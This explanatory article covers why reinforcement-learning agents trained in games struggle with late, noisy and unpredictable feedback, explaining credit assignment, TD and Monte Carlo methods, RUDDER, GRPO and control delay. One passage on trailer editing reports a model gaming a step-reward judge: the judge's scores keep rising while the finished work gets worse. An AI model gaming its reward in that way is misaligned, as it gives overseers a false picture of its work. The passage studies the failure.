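# Why agents trained in games can fail when feedback is late, noisy and unpredictable

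## What games give a learner that the world often does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It tries something, receives a number that reflects how well things went, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers in future. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes this as learning without a teacher and notes that in many real problems the number comes late or seldom.

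Researchers have tested the method on games for most of its history. *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that board games suit this purpose because they are very hard to play well, yet have a clear measure of success, and a computer can easily simulate the board, the rules and the result. Video games came later, and according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a neural network learned Atari games in 2013 from only the pixels on the screen. Three years later, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, four games to one. These results do not establish whether a program trained this way will work in a warehouse or a shop. That depends on what the games supplied that those places do not.

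### A small game and its vocabulary

A simple example is a game with five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a counter that starts on square 3. On each turn the program moves the counter one square left or right. Reaching square 5 wins the game and earns 1 point. Reaching square 1 loses the game and earns nothing. The moves in between also earn nothing.

The program that observes the counter and moves it is the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Three numbers would do here, the probabilities of stepping right from squares 2, 3 and 4; in most current systems the policy is a neural network. The *reward* is the number that follows each move, and the one that training tries to increase. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the counter's start on square 3 to the win or the loss. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on,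 often with later rewards counted for less. If every turn of waiting takes a tenth off a reward's value, the return from the start of the game is

G = r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.9² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ for the second, and so on. A win in two moves has a return of 0.9. A win in four, after a detour to square 2, has a return of about 0.73, so the agent has a reason to hurry.

In learning, the agent repeatedly observes the square, the policy picks a move, the board changes and a reward arrives. After one or more episodes, a training procedure adjusts the policy to make the moves that came before high returns more likely. Suppose the policy starts by choosing steps at random, and the agent wins three games in four after a first step to the right but only one in four after a first step to the left. One episode isn't enough to show this difference. In the detour game, the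 step to the left also came before a win, so the procedure will strengthen it along with the useful steps. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is known as *credit assignment*. Over a few hundred episodes, the difference in average returns becomes clear and the policy settles on going right. Anything that obscures this difference or makes episodes scarce makes learning harder.

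### Three properties of a task

Reward clarity is how closely the agent's reward matches the quality of the result. A fair test is whether two well-informed people would give the same outcome the same score, as they would on the five-square board. If a faulty scorekeeper misreports one game in ten at random, the average reward after a step right falls from 0.75 to 0.70, and the average after a step left rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The agent needs more games but still learns to step right. A scorekeeper who rewarded reaching square 1 would do more damage, because more games would strengthen the wrong habit.

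Feedback delay can mean two things. *Reward delay* is the gap between an action and its reward. *Control delay* is how out of date the agent's observations are, or how late its actions take effect. It is useful to measure reward delay in both decisions and clock time, because the two can differ enormously.

An environment is *predictable* when the same action in the same situation nearly always has the same result. Predictability also requires the odds of each result to stay the same over time, which people tend to overlook. An agent can still learn to allow for errors if one move in five goes the wrong way, but if that rate changes every week, what it learned last week may be wrong.

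Here is how five tasks compare. Breakout is the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks.

| Task | Reward clarity | Feedback delay | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exact: win, draw or loss | Long in decisions, since the result comes only at the end | Complete for the board, partial for the opponent's replies |
| Breakout | Exact: points on the screen | Short: points come when the ball hits a brick | High |
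| Walking robot | Fair: engineers write a formula, such as distance covered minus energy used | Short for the reward, but sensors and motors lag | Middling: floors differ and joints wear |
| Recommender | Exact for clicks, vague for lasting value to the user | Weeks for the true outcome | Low: tastes shift, partly because of the recommendations |
| Running a shop | Exact for takings, vague for reputation or staff goodwill | Minutes for a sale, months for a lost regular customer | Low: rivals, weather and fashion all intrude |

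Much of the table's information on the robot and the recommender comes from *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019). Engineers usually cannot observe the wear in a motor or a user's state of mind, so the same action appears to have different results on different days. The paper also notes that a system's owners often do not know exactly what they want to optimise, and that training on one measure tends to reveal others that need protecting. For example, a discount may raise a shop's takings one month but reduce them the next, and the till records only the first effect at the time of the sale.

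### Where the simple picture goes wrong

Breakout does well on all three properties, but some of the best-known successes came in games that do not. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It was scored only on the final position: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a chess game of forty moves a side, the opening move comes 79 moves before any reward. AlphaZero still overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours of training.

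Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon well despite the randomness of the dice. According to MIT's *TD-Gammon* course notes, it received +100 for a win, −100 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and after 1.5 million games against itself it played about as well as the best humans. Dice can even help a learner by putting it in positions it would not have chosen. Go has no dice, and *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, a 1993 paper, describes a program that had to pick moves partly at random to see enough of the game. Its simplest network still took 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak opponent. Dice also have the same odds in every game, unlike the demand for a product such as umbrellas, which can change.

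These games all have an exact score and can be repeated quickly and cheaply, though they don't all offer quick rewards or certainty. Silver and colleagues report 44 million chess games in nine hours of training, or about 1,360 a second, spread over 5,000 specialised chips. Each move took 40 milliseconds, so in a game of forty moves a side, a reward eighty decisions away arrived in about three seconds. A shopkeeper who learns each quarter how the business is doing gets forty results in ten years.

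AlphaZero also knew the rules perfectly, so it could simulate 800 continuations of the game before each training move. A shopkeeper who is considering a price rise cannot try out hundreds of options before choosing one.

*The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Riezler, 2019) describes the rewards in games as "unambiguous, accurate, and plentiful". A game of chess gives only one reward, so the rewards are plentiful only because an agent can play many games. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) puts more emphasis on how clearly the reward is defined. According to that paper, agents trained in simulation did not make the leap from closed problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards" to open-ended ones with many competing and seemingly ill-defined rewards. Both points seem right, but a task can have one advantage without the other. A recommender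 has a vague reward but can try things on millions of users at once. A warehouse robot may have a fairly clear reward, but it has only one body to learn with, which is why engineers turn to simulators.

Some of the convenience comes from the researchers rather than the game. Most video games run in real time, and a slow player loses. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) trained an agent on 395 small browser games with a virtual clock, which paused while the model worked out its next action and then advanced by a fixed three seconds. In the test, the clock kept running while the model worked. Readers need to know which kind of clock was used to judge a claim that an agent "mastered a game".

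Psychologists studying human experts had already drawn a similar boundary. Kahneman and Klein (2009) came from rival schools, one sceptical of experts and one admiring, but they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had a proper chance to learn them. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses can meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Poker meets them despite the luck of the cards, because players get better at spotting good bets with practice. Robin Hogarth had coined the term "wicked" for settings in which experience misleads. His example was an early twentieth-century physician who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and gave them the disease with his unwashed hands. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*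 (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later defined a learning environment as kind when the setting in which a person learns matches the one in which they apply the lesson, and wicked when the two differ systematically. Random noise alone doesn't make an environment wicked, though a very noisy kind environment may allow worse predictions than some wicked ones. A larger sample helps average out noise but may do nothing about a mismatch.

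### Three ways to fail

When people report that an agent failed, they may mean any of three things, which call for different repairs. The same distinction between where an agent learns and where it works helps to tell them apart.

In a *learning failure*, the agent cannot learn a good policy from the feedback it receives. The failure is visible on the training task itself if someone measures performance with a score they trust. If the scorekeeper on the five-square board reports results by tossing a coin, the agent cannot learn to prefer the right-hand end. Poor feedback does not always do this much harm. Riezler describes work from 2018 in which 800 human ratings of translations, on a five-point scale, were enough to train a model to estimate the ratings. Using those estimates as the reward improved a translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference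 translations. Training on human judgements has since become a normal part of building language models.

In a *transfer failure*, a policy that does well under its training conditions acts badly under new ones. If the agent is trained until it always steps right, and the winning and losing ends of the board are then swapped, it still steps right and loses, even though the feedback during training was perfect and the policy fitted the old board perfectly. The best-known case is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator is used in the real setting.

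An *adaptation failure* occurs when an agent does not adjust after a change like this. If the ends stay swapped for a thousand games, an agent with a fixed policy will still be losing at the end. An agent that kept learning could recover, but only if it still sometimes stepped left, because otherwise it would never find the win.

Measuring an agent's performance in the simulator, soon after deployment and again later helps distinguish failures of learning, transfer and adaptation. Suppose an agent that sets prices earns 95% of the best possible margin in its simulator, 60% in its first week in a real shop and 60% in its twentieth. It learned well but transferred badly, and it is not adapting. If it had earned 60% in the simulator too, the training would be the place to look. If it had earned 95% in the simulator, 93% in the first week and 60% in the twentieth, the shop's customers probably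 changed and the agent did not. One measurement in the shop would not be enough to distinguish these cases.

Once training ends, a policy normally receives no rewards. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, for instance, a program that read the game's score was used only to supply rewards during training. The policy's only inputs were screen images, its own past actions and the actions it had queued. Late or noisy rewards therefore cannot affect such an agent in use, although late observations and unfamiliar conditions can. Late results can explain an agent's failure in a shop, for example, only if the agent was learning there or had earlier learned from results that were just as late.

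In the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call the usual practice of training a policy and then freezing it "train-then-fix". They trace it through TD-Gammon and AlphaGo to policies that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in fusion experiments. They think it worked because the environments did not change, were easy to simulate, or the policy was used only briefly. They want agents to keep learning wherever they still receive a reward, as two commercial systems do. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from users' responses. Releasing a model and gathering the data for its next update takes one and a half to two hours. Cursor Tab came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company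 Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to riders and updates itself from the outcomes. Lyft credits it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

These two successes were picked to support a case, so they are weak evidence of how often learning during use goes well. They are also rather like games, because the outcome is easy to record and comes soon, and the system gets an enormous number of tries. Neither shows that an agent could learn in the same way from one shop's quarterly results.

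A network whose weights are fixed can still adapt to a degree. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe policies that identify their current conditions during operation and adjust to them, and a language model can respond to feedback that appears in its input. Silver and Sutton count this as adaptation, though they observed in April 2025 that language-based systems typically carried little or nothing over from one episode to the next. Researchers therefore need to test for a failure to adapt and can't infer it just because training has stopped.

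### What stands in the way of learning on the job

If fixed policies go stale, the obvious remedy is to let agents learn where they work. The list of obstacles that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew up in 2019 explains much of the reluctance. In plain words, an agent for real use may have to cope with the following:

1. learning from fixed logs of what an earlier controller did;
2. learning on the live system from few samples;
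3. very large or continuous ranges of observations and actions;
4. safety limits that it must never, or hardly ever, break;
5. conditions that it cannot fully observe, or that change;
6. rewards that are unspecified, combine several aims or depend on attitudes to risk;
7. operators who want to understand its decisions;
8. a need to decide at the speed of the system it controls;
9. long or unknown delays in sensors, actuators or rewards.

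Items 5, 6 and 9 on the list cover predictability, reward clarity and feedback delay. The first two items describe the lack of easy repetition, and safety limits make this worse because an agent on a live system cannot freely try bad actions to find out how bad they are. Riezler objected that the list gives too little weight to the problems of learning from people. When users are the only source of reward, their feedback is often ambiguous or misdirected, and there is little of it.

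The data problem persists. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that work with people and have little data, names two central challenges. An agent in use often has too little exploratory experience to learn from one individual alone, and the setting can change so much between deployments that designers have to rework the algorithm itself.

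## Estimating what late rewards do to learning

An agent that can gather only a little experience has to learn as much as it can from each result. Credit assignment is harder when the result comes late, because by then the agent has usually done many other things, any of which may have caused it. Before training starts, an engineer can estimate how much a delay will harm learning, based on the number of decisions between the action and the reward, the length of the wait, and the agent's learning method.

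### Two ways to learn from a late reward

Many methods estimate the *value* of each situation, the return the agent can expect from there. With good estimates, the agent can judge a move by whether it leads to a better situation, without waiting for the game to end. The methods differ in the evidence they use to make these estimates.

*Monte Carlo learning* waits until the episode is over and moves the estimate towards the return that actually followed:

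V(s) ← V(s) + α [G − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of situation s, G is the return, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that each update closes. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD, does not wait. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount, which was 0.9 in the five-square game. TD uses one estimate, V(s′), to correct another, so the correction is biased while V(s′) is wrong.

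An agent moves forward through ten squares in a row and receives a reward of 1 for leaving the last. There is no discount, so every square's true value is 1. Every estimate starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. In the first episode, TD changes only the tenth square's estimate, to 0.1, because all the others lead to a square with an estimate of 0. In the second episode, the ninth square's estimate rises to 0.01. The first square's estimate doesn't change until the tenth episode, when it becomes 10⁻¹⁰, and it takes about 100 episodes to reach 0.5. With Monte Carlo learning, the first square's estimate passes 0.5 after seven episodes and reaches 0.65 after ten.

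On a chain like this, the number of episodes TD needs to bring the first square's estimate halfway to its correct value is roughly the number of steps divided by the learning rate, so twenty squares would take about 200 episodes. But *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) reports that, for delayed rewards in general, the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps the reward is delayed.

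Monte Carlo learning looks far better so far only because nothing on the chain is random. If a fair coin toss also added 1 to or subtracted 1 from the reward at each step, returns from the first square would still average 1, but their standard deviation would be about 3.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the Monte Carlo estimate would keep fluctuating by about 0.7 either side of the true value, however long training went on. Statisticians call this problem high variance. A lower learning rate would steady the estimate but slow learning.

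TD handles this kind of noise better than Monte Carlo learning, partly because it can pool what it learns from different routes to the same state. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young et al., 2024) describes a small problem that is hard for both methods. The agent has ten possible first actions. One leads down a chain of 20 steps to a guaranteed reward of 0.01. The other nine all lead to the same state, followed by one of 101 random outcomes that average zero. Monte Carlo learning failed because it estimated the nine actions separately, and at least one of them usually looked better than 0.01 by luck. One-step TD pooled the nine correctly but was slow to pass the 0.01 back along the chain.

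Practical systems often mix the two. An *n-step* method adds the next n real rewards to an estimate of all later ones. It is plain TD when n = 1 and Monte Carlo when n is as long as the episode.

People may assign credit more crudely than either method. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, had volunteers search a grid for the most valuable of four targets over 40 episodes. A model that gave every step in an episode equal credit matched the volunteers' performance better than models using TD. The TD models did worse than the volunteers at first but eventually overtook them, partly because the volunteers explored much less.

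### Decisions and days

Discounting keeps the sum of future rewards from growing without limit and reduces the noise from distant events, but it also shrinks distant rewards. With a discount of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of its value. The best policy under that discount would give up 100 points 500 steps from now for one point now. Raising the discount to 0.999 makes the same reward count for 61%, but includes more of the noise from the 500 steps in between.

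The discount applies once per decision, however much time passes between decisions. Five hundred decisions take 50 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second, but more than 16 months for one that acts once a day. An engineer who makes an agent act more often should also adjust the discount, because otherwise a reward that arrives after the same delay will count for less.

Late results also limit how many times an agent can correct its policy in a given period. If a game lasts one second, an agent can play about 7.8 million games one after another in 90 days. If a decision's result takes 90 days to appear, the agent can complete only one round in that time. Running trials in parallel only partly helps. A bank that makes 10,000 loans in one day will know a good deal about that day's lending policy three months later, but it will have had only one chance to correct it. Credit assignment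 may be easy for the bank, because each customer's result follows from a single decision. In a one-second game with fifty moves, the result comes quickly, but it is harder to tell which moves caused it.

Simulators remove the wait for feedback. Researchers who own one can generate millions of episodes at negligible cost, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). They would still need a believable simulation of the bank's borrowers.

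Simple arithmetic gives a rough check on a proposed task. For example, an agent might set a shop's prices each morning and receive one reward, the profit for the quarter. About 90 decisions separate the first prices from the reward. With a discount of 0.99, the reward counts for about 40% of its full value on the first morning, which is tolerable. If nothing were random, one-step TD with a learning rate of 0.1 would need about 900 episodes to move its estimate for the first morning halfway to the correct value. At four quarters a year, that would take 225 years. In a three-second game with the same number of decisions, it would take 45 minutes. Without noise, Monte Carlo learning would need far fewer quarters, but each quarter's profit also depends on the weather, the competition and the prices set on the other 89 mornings.

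### Delaying the rewards in a video game

These calculations leave out the neural network, which has to learn to interpret images as well as choose actions. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) tested how delay affects agents that learn from images, using ViZDoom, a research platform built on the first-person shooter *Doom*. The agent walked through a maze while its health fell by 6 units every 8 steps, and it had to pick up health kits, each of which gave 20 units of health and a reward of 1. An episode lasted 525 steps, or a minute of game time. In the delayed versions, both the health and the reward arrived 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps after the agent touched the kit.

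The researchers compared several TD methods with a *finite-horizon* Monte Carlo method, which adds up only the rewards from a fixed number of coming steps, at most 32. When rewards were not delayed, the Monte Carlo agent finished with an average health of 77.1 out of 100, and a 20-step TD agent with 78.3.

A delay of 2 steps, about a fifth of a second, cut the scores of the Monte Carlo and 20-step agents by 8–12%, to around 70, and those of the 5-step TD agents by 30–40%. With a delay of 8 steps, about a second, the Monte Carlo and 20-step agents lost 30–70% of their scores, and the 5-step agents could hardly survive to the end of an episode. At 32 steps, every method scored almost nothing. The late arrival of health explains only part of this decline, because an agent loses just 24 units of health during a 32-step wait.

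The finite-horizon Monte Carlo method held up best at the delays where any method still worked. This is surprising because it ignores everything beyond 32 steps, so late rewards should have hurt it most. It also did about as well as 20-step TD when kits were so rare that a human player took 44 steps on average to get from one to the next.

Amiranashvili and colleagues think the explanation is in how the network learns to process images. Monte Carlo learning trains the network on actual rewards, while TD trains it partly on its own early guesses. To test this, they trained the image-processing layers with one method, froze them, and then retrained the rest of the network in a combat game scored by kills. When they used 20-step TD for the retraining, the agent scored 18.0 with image layers trained by TD and 31.8 with image layers trained by Monte Carlo.

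The same paper compares a clean reward of 1 for each kit with a noisier one, the change in health. Health dropped only on every eighth step and rose by varying amounts, because it could not exceed 100. The Monte Carlo agent scored within 1% of its earlier result. The TD agents got significantly worse, especially those using 5 steps. This noise was fairly benign, since the change in health, though jumpy, is a true measure of how the agent is doing.

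Finite-horizon Monte Carlo did badly when the only reward came at the end of the episode, a condition that matters a great deal outside games. When the episode ended with the first kit, it scored 43.3, while 20-step TD scored 75.9. The final reward entered only one Monte Carlo update per episode, whereas TD could pass it back to all the earlier steps. Monte Carlo's good results under delay therefore apply when late rewards arrive steadily, and don't carry over to a single reward at the end of a long task.

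### When the horizon gets longer

The longest delay in that experiment was under four seconds. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough data would solve the problem on much longer tasks. They trained simulated robots from logs of up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount. All four standard methods they tried failed completely on the hardest of the four tasks, which involved moving a set of cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger did not fix the method they tried it on.

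They blame errors that build up as TD updates each estimate from a later one. To isolate this effect, they built combination locks with 256 to 4,096 positions, in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the lock got longer, the performance of one-step TD fell faster than that of 64-step TD, which needs 64 times fewer updates to carry an estimate back the same distance. Adding up more real rewards before using an estimate also helped substantially on the robot tasks.

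*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon in this way, by training on fixed-length stretches of an episode, can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. Suppose a cheap machine part works as well as a sound one for 49 days, then breaks on the fiftieth. An agent trained on ten-day stretches, each scored only by what happens within it, can't learn that buying the cheap part led to the breakdown, however many records it has.

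### One reward for a whole task

Language-model agents have the same problem on a larger scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 new methods for assigning credit in language-model training between January 2024 and July 2026. A model solving a mathematics problem writes one long answer, but an agent that browses the web or fixes software takes from ten to more than a hundred turns and gets a response from the outside world at each one. In one software set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Often the only reward is a pass or fail at the end.

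The usual training method, GRPO, handles this very simply. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i gets a score that depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

Every token in the attempt then receives the same score. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each token in the successes gets about +1.6 and each token in the failures about −0.5. A wrong turn in a successful attempt gets the same +1.6 as the step that solved the problem. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out a second weakness. When all eight attempts have the same result, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome. For a task that the model solves one time in twenty, this happens in about two groups out of three.

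Zhang roughly estimates that the signal for each action, relative to the noise, is about a hundred times weaker in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one. Training on final results works better than this suggests. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, it raised the average score on three sets of agent tasks from 30.9 to 46.3 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 44.2 to 55.2 for the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Over many attempts, useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures, as the step to the right did on the five-square board.

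Training on the final result may work less well partly because some attempts mix good and bad turns. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. Training on the final result raised scores by at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, on three kinds of task that averaged 30–40 turns. The gain was only 0.05 on Fine Cut, which covers sound and transitions and took more than 60 turns. An AI judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on Fine Cut as good and 36% as bad, so a single score for the whole attempt was bound to be wrong for many of them. On the task of choosing shots, the judge rated 55% as good and 9% as bad. Fine Cut also involves different work and a different scoring rule, so the mix of good and bad turns may not explain the whole gap.

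Some developers keep attempts short early in training. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose limit on tool calls starts small and rises to 75 turns. Its developers reason that extra turns early in training mostly prolong failures. When they allowed all 75 turns from the start, performance declined as training went on. The right length seems to depend on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a higher limit on turns helped agents with tasks that spanned several apps, but hurt them and made training unstable on a test of calling software functions.

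### Moving the reward to where it was earned

The ideal way to measure an action's credit is to return to the exact situation, try something else, and compare the average returns. A player can do this in a game with a save point, but it is rarely possible in a shop, and a written log may be a poor substitute. Suppose a support agent offers refunds only to angry customers, the log doesn't record anger, and every customer stays. Nobody can tell from the log whether the refunds made any difference. Zhang proves that such records can even fail to show whether an action helped or did harm.

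Return redistribution, the method behind RUDDER, replaces the missing experiment with a prediction. A neural network learns from completed episodes to predict the final return, and it updates its prediction at every step. Each action then receives the change in the prediction as its reward:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

On the five-square board with random play, the chance of winning is 25% from square 2, 50% from square 3 and 75% from square 4. Suppose an agent starts on square 3, steps left, then takes three steps right and wins. Originally, it gets a single point at the end. After redistribution, the step left gets −0.25, so it is penalized even though the agent won. Each step right gets +0.25, and the starting position gets the remaining 0.5. The total is still 1, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the best policies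 unchanged as long as the total stays the same, even if the shares are inaccurate.

The RUDDER paper compares learning from delayed rewards to repairing watches for sale. A dealer knows the repair cost at once but learns the delivery cost later. If the dealer could predict each brand's delivery cost, they would add it to the repair cost straight away. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo and exponentially faster than TD methods. It also improved scores on Atari games, especially those with late rewards. Several recent methods for language models, including RED and SPA-RL, derive from RUDDER.

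Redistribution can fail in several ways. The network needs completed episodes with different results, so it has little to learn from if the agent has never succeeded or if results take a year. The network can also assign credit to late states that belongs to earlier actions, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the "explaining away" problem. If the last screen of an episode shows the running total, for instance, a network can predict the return perfectly from that screen and give no credit to the actions that produced it. Lastly, a good predictor may rely on signs of success that don't cause it. A customer who asks about delivery times is probably about to buy, but an agent that brings up delivery times with everyone won't necessarily sell more.

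### Skipping the predictable parts

Ramesh and colleagues deal with delay by compressing the parts of an episode in which nothing surprising happens. Their method, Chunked-TD, uses a standard blend of Monte Carlo and TD:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ [λ Gₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁)]

When λ is 1 this is the Monte Carlo return, and when λ is 0 it is the one-step TD target. Most systems use a single λ throughout, but Chunked-TD sets it at each step to the probability that a learned model gave to what happened next. After a predictable event, λ is close to 1 and the reward passes back to earlier steps almost unchanged, while after a surprising one, λ is low and the method relies on its averaged estimate.

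Chunked-TD suits tasks with long waits for reward and occasional random events. In one test, each episode lasted 200 steps, only 10 of them random, and the right first action added a small bonus to a reward at the end. Across several learning rates, Chunked-TD made fewer wrong first choices than blends with a fixed λ. A bad model only makes it behave more like ordinary one-step TD.

Chunked-TD works poorly when irrelevant parts of the environment change at random. In another test, the agent had to pick up a key at the start and use it 99 steps later, while four unrelated switches flipped at random on every step. Even a perfect model can give each combination of switches a probability of only 1 in 16, so λ stays at about 0.06 and almost nothing gets compressed. The agent missed the treasure in 2,285 of 5,000 episodes on average, no better than with a fixed λ. When the researchers split the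 reward into parts and compressed each part separately, the figure fell to 669, but they had to choose the split by hand. They also tested the method only on problems small enough to store values in a table. A shop has many irrelevant things that change unpredictably, such as the weather and football results, so Chunked-TD would probably help least where rewards come latest.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

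A more direct remedy is to reward good steps as they happen. For language-model agents, the reward usually comes from a second model that scores each turn, and the scoring can be quite subtle. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that had to remove a song from every playlist. It deleted the song from one playlist but overlooked another that it had already seen. Their system gives the turn +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for ignoring known information, for a total of −0.1. A turn that breaks a core requirement of the task gets −0.9, whatever else it achieves.

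This scheme raised the smaller model's average score from 46.3 with final rewards only to 50.4, and the larger model's from 55.2 to 65.1. Two other ways of scoring individual steps did less well. On the smaller model they scored 40.5 and 44.5, both worse than final rewards alone. On the larger model, one helped and the other hurt. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which trains a separate network to estimate the value of each step, reports smaller gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate. The judges also make many mistakes. The one used by Zhong and colleagues agreed with another AI's labels 74% of the time.

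The trailer-editing experiment shows what can happen when step rewards stay in place too long. Zhao and colleagues trained the model for 50 updates in each of three ways: with the final reward alone, with step rewards added at a constant weight, and with step rewards that faded to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Choosing shots | Fine Cut | All tasks | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
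| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Final reward only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Constant step rewards | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Fading step rewards | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With constant step rewards, the model learned to inspect more footage and reason at greater length, as the judge intended. But it overdid both, gathering evidence until it ran out of turns, and 44% of its attempts ended without a chance to finish properly. The judge's scores kept rising while the quality of the finished work fell. Fading out the step rewards kept most of the benefit and gave the best result on Fine Cut, though that result comes from 26 test tasks. The researchers also chose when to fade the rewards after the first run went wrong, so a team training on a new task would not know the timing in advance.

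RUDDER is less open to this problem because it only redistributes a fixed total reward, whereas added step rewards give the agent a second way to score. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between credit for the whole episode, which is coarse, and credit for single steps, which is noisy. It mixes the two in different proportions at each decision. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Pu and others argue that final results are enough without step rewards, even for long tasks, if the agent explores widely. The shorter tasks Zhao and colleagues used fit that view fairly well, but Fine Cut does not.

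### Measures that stand in for late outcomes

None of these methods makes a 90-day result arrive sooner. When the wait is the problem, developers usually train the agent on something they can measure earlier, such as whether a customer comes back within a week. That allows twelve rounds of learning in 90 days instead of one.

An early stand-in measure is reliable if it captures everything the action does to the late outcome, and if its link to that outcome still holds once an agent starts acting on it. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a shop's records show that customers who return within a week spend £200 over 90 days, and those who don't spend £80. Each extra return then looks worth £120. A coupon that costs £3 per customer raises the share who return from 30% to 40%, which looks like a gain of £12 per customer. But the records, though accurate, describe customers who returned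 because they were loyal. Those who come back for the coupon may spend only £10 more than they would have otherwise, so the coupon would bring in £1 per customer and lose £2.

An agent trained on the weekly figure would send coupons to everyone, and its score would keep improving. User ratings carry a similar risk, since people may rate an answer highly because it pleased them.

A team can find out by continuing to collect the late outcome, even though the agent doesn't train on it. A shop could run several pricing policies on separate groups of customers, rank them by the weekly measure, and check three months later whether ranking them by spending gives the same order. If it doesn't, the stand-in needs to change before the agent trains on it any further. One successful check isn't enough, because the stand-in can stop predicting the late outcome as the policy changes. In the trailer-editing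 experiment, the judge's scores were a stand-in for the quality of the finished edit, and the final results didn't start to fall until about update 30, so a check at update 20 would probably have found nothing wrong.

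## Estimating what late observations and late actions do to a policy

A late reward makes training harder, but a finished policy no longer receives rewards. Control delay affects a policy for as long as it runs, because each action takes effect after the situation it was chosen for has passed.

Suppose the counter on the five-square board now has to stay on square 3, and the end squares no longer end the game. The agent can step left, step right or stay. A sensible rule is to step right from squares 1 and 2, step left from squares 4 and 5, and stay on square 3. With current observations, this rule brings the counter from square 1 to square 3 in two moves and keeps it there. If every observation is two moves old, the same rule fails. When the counter reaches square 3, the agent still observes it on square 1 and steps right again. By the time the agent observes it on square 3, the counter is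 on square 5. The agent then overshoots in the other direction, and the counter keeps swinging between squares 1 and 5.

The same delay would do no harm in the original game, where the best move is always to the right. Control delay matters when the best action depends on something that changes during the delay.

The delay can come from a slow sensor, computer or motor. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total matters for choosing actions. If a robot's camera is 40 ms behind, its computer takes 35 ms and its motors take 25 ms, the control delay is 100 ms, or two steps for a robot that acts every 50 ms.

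### Adding the actions already sent

On the board, the agent can work out where the counter is now if it remembers its last two moves. An old observation of square 1, followed by two steps right, means that the counter is on square 3 and should stay there. The standard repair for control delay gives the policy this information:

input = (last observed state, every action sent since then)

The repair adds recent actions to the policy's input, which multiplies the number of possible inputs. With 4 possible actions and a delay of 5 steps, each observation can be paired with 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of recent actions. With a delay of 10 steps, there are more than a million. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each possible input, but its input still gets longer. For a simulated humanoid with 21 motor controls, a delay of 5 steps adds 105 numbers. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for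 Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) notes that policies are hard to learn directly from these enlarged inputs.

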